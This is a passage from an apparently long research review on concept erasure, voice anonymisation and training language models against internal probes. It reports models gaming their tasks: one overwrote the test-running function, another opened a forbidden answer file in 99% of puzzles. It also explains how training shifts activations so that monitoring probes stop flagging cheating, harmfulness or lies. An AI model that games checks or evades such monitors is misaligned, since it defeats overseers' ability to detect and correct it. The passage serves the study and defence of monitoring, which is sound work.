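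The proofs assume that the encoder below the adversarially trained layers is frozen. The failures also appeared in experiments without this assumption, using fine-tuned language models and ordinary losses.

Kumar and colleagues also criticise Elazar and Goldberg's test, because an attribute can be readable from a layer without affecting the classifier's decisions. That objection is fair if the goal is unbiased decisions. It doesn't apply when the goal is privacy, as it was for Srivastava and colleagues, because the harm is then that an attacker can recover the attribute, whether or not the classifier uses it.

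### Exact erasure, for linear classifiers only

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, provably achieves one kind of removal. It applies a fixed edit to the finished activations without training the encoder, so the encoder can't learn to move the attribute elsewhere.

The method relies on a theorem: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activations. The "if" direction is easy to prove. A linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output at the class's average activations. For the usual convex losses, the average loss is at least the loss at the average output. So if all the classes share one average, the classifier can do no better than giving every input the same output.

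LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change, measured by mean squared distance:

> edited x = x − W⁺PW(x − average of x)

The matrix W rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original activations.

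*LEACE* tests this on short biographies by erasing gender from the last layer of BERT, a language model. Logistic regression then predicted a person's gender no better than guessing, while the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often that classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, its accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158.

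Erasing an attribute harms performance far more when the task depends on it. The same paper describes erasing part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of several language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the increase depends partly on how much other information the edit destroys.

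The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. As with concept whitening, an attribute can be uncorrelated with the activations and still be readable from them. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase one attribute at a time from the outputs of four vision models for photographs of celebrities. A linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as the theorem requires, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. A small nonlinear network reached 0.86 to 0.90.

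They also prove that correlation between the task and the attribute limits even linear erasure. In their medical example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the attribute to hide is a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A perfect diagnosis score, 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, would therefore average 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without, and a linear probe could use that difference to detect tubes. The edit can make the averages equal without losing the diagnosis by lowering the scores of images with tubes. But then, among patients with the same diagnosis, a lower score indicates a tube.

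| X-ray representation | Diagnosis, linear probe (AUC) | Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| LEACE within each diagnosis | 0.865 | 0.767 |

The last row is He and colleagues' variant, which equalises the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. It hides the tube about as well as LEACE does and keeps most of the information about the diagnosis. By design, it doesn't remove what the diagnosis itself implies about the tube. Neither method hid the tube from the attackers in the right-hand column, which could be nonlinear and were given the diagnosis.

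This conflict probably also explains why the gender difference returned in the biographies. That difference is measured within each profession, but LEACE equalises only the overall averages for men and women.

LEACE edits a model after training. If developers imposed the same constraint during training, the encoder could learn to store the attribute nonlinearly. The *LEACE* paper leaves open whether it would.

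### Replacing the voice

Recent speaker anonymisers have been much more successful than Srivastava and colleagues' encoder, mostly using different methods. An anonymiser takes a recording and produces a new one with the same words in another voice. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 36 such systems that teams submitted in 2024. The attackers in the test also have the anonymiser, so they can run their own training data through it and train a new speaker verification system on the output. Every anonymiser is therefore tested against a newly trained classifier, the same check that showed the encoders in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments had not fully removed the attributes they were trained to hide.

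On the original recordings, the EER was 4.6%. Six systems raised it above 40%, though two of them broke the challenge's rules. The best reached 49.5%, which is almost perfect anonymity. It transcribed the recording and had a speech synthesiser read out the transcript, so it kept only the speaker's words. Word error rose only from 1.85% to 3.75%, but a classifier recognised the speaker's emotion just 30.6% of the time, compared with 71% for the original speech and 25% for guessing among four emotions. Another system chose at random, for each recording, between this method and one that keeps more of the original delivery. Its EER was 41.3%, and emotion recognition was 47%.

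These systems limit what can get through instead of penalising a classifier's success. Champion (2023), in *Anonymizing Speech*, compared the two approaches in a speech anonymiser. Adversarial training of the layer that carries the words had limited success in removing information about the speaker. Vector quantisation, which replaces each list of activations with the nearest entry in a fixed set, worked significantly better. Two speakers' slightly different versions of a sound can become the same entry, and no later classifier can use that entry alone to tell which speaker produced it.

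Even a high EER shows protection only against the attackers that someone has tried. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) calls the retrained attacker the strongest known, with some exceptions. *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (2025) describes an attack that recognises people by how long they hold each sound. The attack learns from ordinary speech, so an attacker can use it against different anonymisers without retraining. An anonymiser that changes the voice but keeps the speaker's timing leaves this cue in place.

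Some people can also remain easy to recognise even when the average EER is high. One anonymiser in the challenge had an EER of 34% for women but only 20% for men. *VoxAnon* (2026), a new test set, pairs three anonymisers with four attackers because earlier work found that the risk to each speaker depends considerably on both.

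## Why can a probe fail after training, and how can one tell what changed?

When a model trains against a probe, the probe's score can fall because the model has dropped the property the probe detects or because it now stores that property somewhere else. Similarly, in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, adversaries scored close to chance on layers from which a new classifier could still recover the writer's race. Several other tests help distinguish the two cases, but none is enough by itself.

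### A layer with two numbers

Take a network that should tell waterbirds from landbirds but goes by the background instead. Let c be +1 when there is water behind the bird and −1 when there is land. Suppose that a layer produces only two numbers and stores the background as (c, 0), that a frozen probe reads the first number, and that the network answers "waterbird" whenever c is +1. Training could leave the layer in any of these states:

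| State after training | Layer | Frozen probe (AUC) | Retrained probe (AUC) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background moved | (0, c) | 0.5 | 1.0 | Can still follow the background |
| Background gone | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Cannot follow the background |
| Encoding unchanged, behaviour changed | (c, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | Ignores the background |

If the first number is always 0, every photograph gets the same score. AUC counts ties as half, so the frozen probe gets 0.5. That result doesn't show whether the information about the background moved to other numbers or disappeared. Retraining the probe does, but a retrained probe scores 1.0 whether the network still uses the background to answer or ignores it. Telling those two cases apart requires checking the network's answers, for example by pasting the same bird onto both backgrounds and seeing whether the answer changes.

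In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) produced all three states in DINOv2. They trained it on 2,066 birds whose background always matched their type, so the labels fit the background as well as they fit the bird. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. They then estimated the direction in which activations differ between water and land backgrounds, and penalised the network for relying on it. With the penalty fixed on the original direction, accuracy rose, but the network re-encoded the background along a new direction. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this change and raised worst-case accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

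Once the direction was kept up to date, the result depended on the penalty's formula. In the two-number example, if the next layer multiplies the first number, h, by a weight u, one penalty amounts to u², which falls only if the next layer stops using the background. Another amounts to (uh)², which also falls if h shrinks to zero. The original probe still detected the background almost perfectly after training with the u² penalty. With (uh)², the representations of the water and land versions of each bird type merged, and even a new nonlinear probe failed. Worst-case accuracy was at least 93% with both penalties, so the network's answers alone would not have shown which change had occurred.

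A frozen probe can also keep a high AUC but never flag anything, because its cutoff no longer fits the scores. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the frozen harmfulness probes' scores for harmful and harmless replies both fell below the cutoff, but the two groups remained separable.

A property can also survive in the relation between two numbers. Let r be an unrelated feature that is randomly +1 or −1, and let the layer store (r, cr). The two numbers are equal for water and opposite for land, so multiplying them gives c. But neither number alone gives any information about c, and any weighted sum of the two has an AUC of 0.5, so the background would seem to be gone if one checked only with a retrained linear probe. Fel and colleagues found a code of this general kind when they applied LEACE, the linear erasure method, to a middle layer of DINOv2 during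 training. At that layer, a retrained linear probe had an AUC of 0.59, while a nonlinear probe's was above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear probes worked again.

### What behaviour implies about the layers

If the answers still depend on the background, then information about the background must be present in every layer it passes through on the way. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which says that computing on data can't increase its mutual information with anything else. If the answer y depends only on a layer's activations h, then:

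> I(c; y) ≤ I(c; h)

The proof takes the information that h and y together hold about c and splits it up in two ways:

> I(c; h) + I(c; y | h) = I(c; y) + I(c; h | y)

I(c; y | h) is the information that the answer y adds about c when h is already known. It is zero because the network computes y from h. Since I(c; h | y) can't be negative, I(c; h) is at least as large as I(c; y). *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives this proof for a property with two values, and *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) extends the argument through the successive layers of a network.

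Suppose water and land backgrounds are equally common and the answers match the background 90% of the time, with errors equally likely for each. The answers then carry about 0.53 bits of information about the background (1 bit minus 0.47 bits of remaining uncertainty), so every layer between the input and the answers must carry at least that much. If a retrained probe on one of those layers scores at chance, the probe is failing to extract information that the layer contains.

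"Layer" must mean everything the later layers receive. In a language model, later layers use the activations at every word so far, so a probe on the last word can find nothing even when the activations at an earlier word contain the information. Sampling each word at random doesn't affect the argument, because the randomness adds no information about c.

The inequality doesn't account for how easy the information is to read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted text, which holds the same information about any label as the plain text, though a reader without the key can't use it. Processing can also make information easier to use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about any task as the sentence BERT read, yet are much more useful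 in practice.

If a network still uses some information, its later layers must be able to decode it, which limits how hard training can make that information for a probe to read. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small artificial network. When they removed the nonlinear block above a nonlinear code and left only a linear output, a nonlinear probe could still read the property (explaining 93% of its variance), but the network could no longer use it and its accuracy fell to 50%. So a probe as flexible as the rest of the network, with enough data, should find anything the network still uses, but most probes are much simpler.

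The inequality also can't show that a property is absent from the layer, because a property that has no effect on the answers may still be there, as in the last row of the table.

### How a penalty reaches the activations

The difference between gradient pressure and reward pressure comes out of a short calculation. Let π(y) be the probability that a language model writes the reply y, and q(y) the probe's score on the activations that the model produces for y. The expected penalty is the sum of π(y)q(y) over all possible replies. Both factors depend on the model's weights, so the product rule gives its gradient as:

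> Σ q(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇q(y)

Because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), both sums are averages over the replies that the model writes:

> gradient = average of q(y) ∇log π(y) + average of ∇q(y)

The sampling term, which contains log π, changes how likely each reply is. The activation term, which contains ∇q, changes the probe's score on a reply whose wording stays the same. Fel and colleagues make the same split. Gradient pressure includes the activation term. Reward pressure treats q(y) as a constant, which leaves only the sampling term, known in reinforcement learning as a policy gradient. Wehner and Fritz applied their differentiated penalty to online comments that the model had not written, so it had only an activation term.

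For a linear probe with weights v, the activation term pushes activations in the direction −v. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* applies the loss max(0, 1 + score) to each token in replies to both harmful and harmless prompts, so every token that scores above −1 gets the same push along −v. Shifting all activations by a constant is one easy way to reduce this loss, which explains why the two groups of replies crossed the frozen probe's boundary together.

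Training on the task loss can then restore what the penalty removed. Suppose the output is h₁ + 0.5h₂ and the target is c, so the layer (c, 0) gives the right output. If a strong penalty forces h₁ to 0, the output becomes 0 and the squared error rises from 0 to 1. Now let h₂ = bc, with b starting at 0. The error is (1 − 0.5b)², and its slope at b = 0 is −1, so training increases b until it reaches 2. The layer is then (0, 2c) and the output is right again. Fel and colleagues prove a more general version for a two-layer linear network, in which the new encoding grows along directions that the later layer already uses, and grows faster the more the property helps with the task.

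Reward pressure has no such direct push. Suppose, as in the first section, that a layer's activations h become Rh and the next layer's weights V become VR⁻¹. Every reply keeps its probability, so log π doesn't change and the sampling term is zero for this kind of change. The probe's score changes from v·h to v·Rh, so the activation term generally isn't zero. A model under gradient pressure can therefore lower its penalty just by re-encoding the same reply, but no term in the reward-pressure update favours doing so.

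Training that penalises high probe scores can favour replies that happen to escape the probe. Suppose a model writes two programs that both cheat on a test, and the probe gives one a score of 0.9 and the other 0.3. The update compares each score with the average of 0.6, so it makes the 0.9 program less likely and the 0.3 program more likely. Over time, the model learns the kind of cheating that the probe misses. The update also changes weights that the model uses for every text, so its activations for other replies can shift.

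If the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model rather than the model being trained, the latter can't raise its reward by shifting its own activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) rewards a model for generating useful training tasks, and notes that shifted activations can't raise this reward because it depends only on the text of the task.

### Won't reinforcement learning find it anyway?

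Critics of this distinction say that reinforcement learning is still optimisation. If a model gets more reward for cheating with activations that the probe can't read, enough training should lead it to do so, only more slowly.

The usual guarantees for policy gradients assume that the reward for a given reply is fixed. When the probe reads the model being trained, the reward also depends on the model's weights, and the update leaves out that part of the gradient. The update therefore no longer follows the full gradient of expected reward, so a new encoding of the same behaviour could earn a higher reward without training pushing the model towards it.

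The critics are right, though, that training can reinforce replies that cheat and escape the probe. If one reply in 10,000 does so, a run that samples 256 replies at each of 400 steps will produce about ten of them. In a case reported in the blog post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, the hacks that emerged were simple and obvious. The model almost never wrote subtler ones, so training had little chance to strengthen them. Longer runs sample more replies, which makes subtler hacks more likely to appear and be reinforced.

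Activations can also shift under reward pressure by more than the calculation suggests. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could also pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when a probe fired and passed no gradient through the probe. The model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already missed. Once cheating was common, the probe's scores were also lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's activations for the same programs, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

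Learning to cheat doesn't seem to have caused this shift by itself. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged programs from training instead of penalising them, some models still learned to cheat, but the probe's score on a given program didn't fall. One possible explanation is that making low-scoring programs more likely also strengthens the activations that accompany them, which then appear when the model processes other programs. The shift was somewhat larger when the probe accounted for more of the early reward, although the correlation was weak (0.24 in absolute value).

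In Fel and colleagues' arithmetic task, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 when the probe affected only the reward, and to 0.57 when gradients passed through it. So the derivation seems to get the main difference right, but a probe can still lose accuracy when it affects only the reward.

### Telling drift from evasion

Some of this movement would happen even without a probe in the training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, continued training alone caused the drift that took probes to near chance. Other representations change little. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* cites measurements on three model families in which feature dictionaries built for a base model reconstructed the chat version's activations only 7% to 8% worse. The features that carried over stayed relevant but fired in different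 patterns.

The angle by which a direction rotates is a poor measure of the harm to a probe. If the layer changes from (c, 0) to (c, 1.2c), the direction from one class to the other turns by 50 degrees, but a frozen probe on the first number works as well as before because that number hasn't changed. Fel and colleagues saw almost exactly this in Mistral 7B. Training it with a reward from a frozen copy turned the harmfulness direction by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. Training through the probe turned the direction by up to 62 degrees and damaged the probe far more.

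One therefore needs a comparison run with the same data, the same number of steps and no penalty before blaming the penalty for a failed probe. Wehner and Fritz had such a comparison for their preference training, in which a text classifier chose the preferred replies instead of a probe. Held-out and retrained probes did worse after training on the classifier's choices than after training on the probe's. If they had looked only at the classifier run, they might have mistaken the probes' poor performance for evasion, even though the model had never trained against a probe.

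### What refitted probes can show

Testing a frozen probe is the right way to find out whether an existing monitor will keep working, provided one checks the probe's cutoff as well as its AUC, but the test gives very little evidence about why the probe failed.

Held-out probes help only if they read something different from the training probe. In the two-number example, when the background moves to (0, c), a held-out probe on the first number fails along with the training probe, while one that reads the sum of the two numbers still gets 1.0. Wehner and Fritz checked that their probes pointed in quite different directions. However, a model that had learned nothing would also have a high held-out AUC, so they go too far in interpreting one as a sign that the model has genuinely changed instead of fooling the training probes.

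Training with one detector can also make others less accurate if they share its weaknesses. Wong and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which a language model judged the programs. By the end of training, the judge's accuracy had dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training had dropped by 30% to 34%. These judges read text, but probes fitted to similar data could also share weaknesses and fail together.

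A retrained probe can follow a property that has moved, but only if the property is still encoded in a form the probe can read. Fel and colleagues suggest refitting the linear probe first, then trying a nonlinear one, then trying other layers. The last resort is to have a separate model read the text, which can catch bad behaviour but doesn't show what can be read inside the trained model. In their harmfulness experiments, nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04 to the AUC, about the same as in a model trained without a harm penalty. So these language models showed little sign of hidden nonlinear codes, although such codes have been shown to be possible in image models and toy networks.

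Retraining a probe also requires enough examples. In Wehner and Fritz's classifier run, retrained probes did worse than held-out ones (0.77 against 0.87), even though retraining gives a probe more freedom to adapt. This is probably because only 11% of the model's replies were still toxic. If Wehner and Fritz retrained the probes on 500 replies, as they did for the original probes, only about 55 would have been toxic. More effective training leaves fewer toxic replies, which makes it harder to fit a new probe on the model's own output.

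*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) probes reinforcement-learning agents for the hidden state of their environment, which raises a related problem. An agent that keeps returning to a few states gives the probe different data from one that visits many, even if both encode the state equally well. The paper therefore also fits probes on data from random play.

A retrained probe may detect a text's topic rather than whether the text is harmful. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, one trained model responded to a harmful request with a harmless dessert recipe that contained the word "bomb". A newly fitted harmfulness probe rated the recipe harmless on average but gave its highest scores to that word. A probe that detects topics will stay accurate as long as the model represents what a text is about, so its AUC may have little to do with what determines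 the model's output.

### Control tasks

A retrained probe can also do well because the probe itself is good at learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, object to Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes with thermometers and liken them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Their remedy is a control task, which uses the same inputs but random labels. For a probe that reads parts of speech, each word gets a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The probe can learn this only by memorising. They define selectivity (a different quantity from Leavitt and Morcos's) as:

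> selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the representation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones at similar accuracy when reading parts of speech. This makes it hard to choose a probe here, because one flexible enough to find a nonlinear code is also more likely to learn the task by itself.

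Random labels don't perfectly isolate the probe's own contribution, either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model to do the probing. It got 74.5% on a control task, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That gap would usually mean it was the least selective method tested, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper suggests that representations may help with random labels too, for example by making it easy to tell which word is which.

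Control labels can also rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes whether an intermediate state of a model's reasoning is enough to recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so position alone doesn't explain their performance. To find out what training changed, one would run the same control before and after. If the real score falls and the control score doesn't, the drop isn't simply due to the probe getting worse at fitting labels in general.

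### Reading the same text with the original model

A probe may give a model's replies lower scores after training because the replies changed or because the model's activations on the same text changed. Wong and colleagues separate these effects by giving the new replies to the original model and applying the probe to its activations. For example, if cheating programs scored 0.9 before training and 0.4 afterwards, and the new programs score 0.7 on the original model, then the new wording accounts for 0.2 of the fall and the changed activations for the other 0.3.

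Fel and colleagues do the reverse, running old replies through the trained model at regular intervals. Both methods hold the text fixed, which removes the problem of changing data. Checking at intervals also helps show the order of changes. Both kinds of evasion were present at the end of Wong and colleagues' runs, and only the earlier checkpoints showed that the wording had changed first.

A drop in the probe's score on the same text doesn't prove that the behaviour persists, because ordinary drift or a genuine change in what the model computes as it reads can lower it too. Wong and colleagues also trained with a probe fitted to earlier examples of this cheat. That training largely suppressed cheating, yet the probe's scores on new runs drifted by 0.32, more than in the runs where cheating took over.

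### Removing a direction and watching behaviour

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by changing the activations and observing the output. *When Does Reward Teach State?* edits an agent's activations along the probe's direction, checks whether the agent's next action changes as predicted, and compares the result with that of an equally large edit in a random direction. The random edit is needed because any large enough disturbance will change some actions.

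If behaviour changes far more than under the random edit, the model was using something along that direction, though not necessarily the named property, as Kumar and colleagues' example of gender and profession showed. A lack of change is harder to interpret. Fel and colleagues repeatedly erased a feature from one layer of their artificial network during training, refitting the erasure as the network adapted. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the feature and 65.2% without it.

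With refitting every 10 steps or more often, a fresh erasure left accuracy at 80%. The network still used the feature through a nonlinear code, which a nonlinear probe read almost perfectly, but the erasure test didn't detect this. With refitting every 20 steps or less often, the feature came back in linear form, and erasing it cut accuracy to about 50%, well below what the network could have managed without the feature. The feature had returned along a direction that also carried other useful information, so the erasure removed both.

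*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* applies a removal test to language models. In the standard Llama 3 8B, deleting the direction associated with refusal raised the average harm score of its replies from 0.09 to 0.76 on a 0-to-1 scale. In models trained against continuously updated probes, the same procedure changed the score by between −0.03 and +0.07, so their safer behaviour evidently doesn't depend on that direction. But even before the deletion, these models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests and mostly deflected them or wrote broken text, so there was hardly any refusal to remove.

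### Behaviour on new inputs

A model that has genuinely changed should behave differently on inputs it never saw in training. In Fel and colleagues' arithmetic task, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, but a forbidden file contained the exact number. The researchers then gave the trained models chess puzzles, with the best move in another forbidden file. The original model opened that file in 30% of puzzles. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the arithmetic task, it opened the file in 99%. After training with a probe in the reward, it opened the file in at most 0.4%, and the share of puzzles it solved honestly rose from the original model's 26% to between 48% and 71%.

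This is stronger evidence than any probe score, because opening a file leaves a record that doesn't depend on reading activations. But it doesn't show what changed inside the model, and the two tasks have a lot in common. The test also depends on how well behaviour is measured. Broken text gets a low harm score too, so if the score falls, developers should check that the replies are still useful. Developers use probes to detect lying because the text is a poor guide, so for lying the test works only on questions where someone has independent evidence of what the model believes.

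### How fast the old behaviour returns

Another test is to train the model on a few examples of the old behaviour and see how quickly it comes back. If the layer still stores (c, 0) and the next layer has set its weight on the first number to zero, retraining only has to restore that weight. If the layer stores (0, 0), retraining also has to rebuild the encoding, which should take longer.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect fast returns. It reports that fine-tuning suppresses behaviour quickly, while representations drift slowly. The models it studies learn a set of rules and then, through fine-tuning, stop using some of them. The paper tests whether the dropped rules are still represented in the old way by fitting a linear probe only on examples of the remaining rules and applying it to the dropped ones. The probe can do well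 only if the dropped rules are intact and share their encoding with the others.

However, a fast return doesn't prove that the old encoding survived. In Fel and colleagues' linear network, the erasure completely removed the unwanted feature from what the output layer received, yet the network began to rebuild it at the first training step, because the feature was still in the input and the output layer still read directions that could carry it. The proper comparison is therefore with a similar model that never learned the behaviour, trained on the same few examples.

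## What happens when language models are trained against toxicity, sycophancy and lie probes?

Training against a probe has made some language models less toxic, less sycophantic or more honest, and has taught others to lie in ways a detector misses. The outcome depends largely on how training uses the probe's score and whether the rest of the training rewards the unwanted behaviour.

### Letting a probe pick the better reply

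Wehner and Fritz needed a model that still wrote toxic text, so they chose a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, that had no safety training. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a dataset of about two million online comments. They labelled a reply toxic if a separate text classifier scored it 0.5 or higher. To build a probe, they averaged the model's activations over each of 500 labelled replies and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. They tried every layer and kept layer 20, where the probe worked best.

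In their first method, the probe chose the least and most toxic of five replies to each prompt, as the first section described. They did this for 10,000 prompts and used most of the resulting pairs for DPO, which minimises this loss:

> loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, π₀ is the same probability under the original model, and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the chosen reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The probe is used only to pick the pairs, so its score doesn't appear in the loss.

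For comparison, the text classifier picked the pairs in a second run, and the average of ten probes did so in a third.

| Who picked the pairs | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original model) | 23% | – | – | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

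The toxicity rates come from 100 test prompts and one training run per method. A rate of 14 in 100 has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the test can't distinguish the probe's 14% from the classifier's 11%. The fall from 23% to 14% could also be partly luck, although toxicity fell in all three runs. The comparison also favours the classifier, which both chose the training pairs and graded the test replies. The models' ability to predict ordinary Wikipedia text was about the same after all three runs.

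Wehner and Fritz suggest that probes did better after the probe runs than after the classifier run because a model has to distinguish chosen replies from rejected ones, which creates an incentive to keep the features that the probe uses. They argue that the classifier run lacks this incentive because the model has no access to the basis for the classifier's judgements.

But the model doesn't receive the probe's scores either. In both cases it trains on pairs of texts with the same loss. The explanation could still hold in a weaker form. Replies that a layer-20 probe can separate must differ in something layer 20 represents, so learning to prefer one over the other may strengthen that representation.

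Alternatively, training on the classifier's choices may simply have removed the replies that the classifier scored as most toxic, leaving mostly borderline cases near its 0.5 cutoff. These would be harder for any probe to separate from harmless replies. Running all the probes on one fixed set of texts would help test this explanation.

### Penalising toxic activations

The second method is meant for a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered social media without picking up its tone. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the same model to predict 10,000 comments from Civil Comments and added a penalty:

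> loss = prediction loss + λ × p, with λ = 1

The number p is the toxicity probability that a frozen probe assigns to the layer-20 activations, averaged over all the words in a training batch. This time the gradient passes through the probe into the model. Fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, whether training used a single probe or ten in turn.

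A difference of three replies in 100 is well within the noise, and the runs that Wehner and Fritz used to choose λ make the effect look even less certain. In those runs, training without a penalty gave 40% toxic replies instead of 38%, and using ten probes in turn at λ = 1 gave 37% instead of 35%. So repeating what seems to be the same set-up changed the result by nearly as much as the penalty did. Raising λ from 1 to 1,000 lowered the share of toxic replies only from 37% to 34%. With two other ways of combining the probes, the share stayed between 36% and 42% with no trend. If the penalty were making the model less toxic, multiplying it by a thousand should have had a clearer effect.

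One likely reason is that the prediction loss rewards the model for predicting toxic words, which works against the penalty. The penalty also applies while the model reads other people's comments, but the test measures what it writes. Training could therefore move its activations to the harmless side of the probe during reading without changing its replies.

The training probe's AUC was 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it. The AUC of held-out probes fell less, from 0.957 to 0.947, and retrained probes did slightly better with the penalty than without it (0.973 against 0.958). Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered all the scores together and mostly preserved their order. The penalty hardly changed the model's behaviour, so these AUCs are weak evidence that the probe would still work after training with a penalty strong enough to change that behaviour.

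Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that both experiments are limited because they used one small model, ran each method only once, relied on noisy measurements, and tested a behaviour that anyone can see in the text. They also say they can't tell whether the model trained on preference pairs stopped computing toxic replies or still represents them and writes something else.

### Sycophancy in single replies

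Wehner and Fritz cite an earlier paper on sycophancy as evidence that penalising a probe's predictions during training can change behaviour. That paper did not train a language model, though. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put their probe inside a reward model, a network that learns from people's preferences to score replies. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so a reward model can learn to favour flattery. The probe read the reward model's activations as it processed a reply, and its output adjusted the score:

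> adjusted reward = reward − λ × sycophancy score

Suppose a flattering reply has a reward of 5 and a sycophancy score of 3, while a franker reply has a reward of 4 and a sycophancy score of −1. With λ = 0.5, subtracting λ times the sycophancy score gives adjusted rewards of 3.5 and 4.5, so the franker reply now has the higher reward. Papadatos and Freedman set λ so that the sycophancy term typically varied three quarters as much as the original reward.

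They fitted the probe to about 400 labelled examples. A probe trained only on questions of opinion would have learned to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They therefore added questions with a right answer and counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

Another language model, OpenChat-3.5, then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the comment with the highest adjusted reward became the answer. The user sometimes mentioned liking or disliking the poem, and GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive than when the user gave no opinion. The positivity gap is the percentage of liked poems that received more positive feedback minus the same percentage for disliked poems. For example, the model Starling-LM gave more positive feedback on 70% of the poems the user liked and 7% of those the user disliked, a gap of 63 points.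 A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero.

With the reward model UltraRM, choosing from more candidates widened the gap under the original reward and narrowed it under the adjusted one. Reward models don't always encourage flattery, though. With the smaller Starling-RM, choosing from more candidates narrowed the gap even under the original reward, and the adjustment narrowed it further.

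This is a mild test of training against a probe. The weights of the writer and the reward model never changed, so the activations could not shift in ways that would make the probe miss sycophancy. The only remaining risk was that one of the 32 comments happened to be sycophantic in a way the probe didn't detect. The probe's training data also included feedback on other poems, which made the test easier.

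### Sycophancy spread across the data

The method depends on finding sycophancy in individual replies, which isn't always possible. Fel and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an open language model that becomes much more sycophantic during DPO. They measured this by asking it factual multiple-choice questions, telling it that its answers were wrong, and counting how often it gave in. Yet a language model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training replies, and more often in the rejected replies than in the chosen ones.

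The suspected cause is how the developers made the pairs. A large model wrote most of the chosen replies and a small one wrote the rejected replies, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic when tested. A model trained to resemble the large model rather than the small one may pick up this tendency even if no single pair shows it.

Using a probe to filter the data barely helped. Removing 30,000 pairs that activated the sycophancy probe reduced sycophancy only slightly, and adjusting the reward of individual examples did no better than training more slowly. What worked was a penalty on how much the model's preference for the chosen reply depended on the sycophancy direction in its activations:

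> penalty = (slope of the preference along the direction × activation along the direction)²

This penalty has the same form as the (uh)² penalty in the previous section. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, it kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO while preserving the gains on other benchmarks. The original direction's AUC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted linear probe still detected it perfectly throughout training. The penalty constrains what the model learns from preference pairs rather than which pairs it is trained on, so it can act even on pairs that contain no visible sycophancy.

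### When does lying pay?

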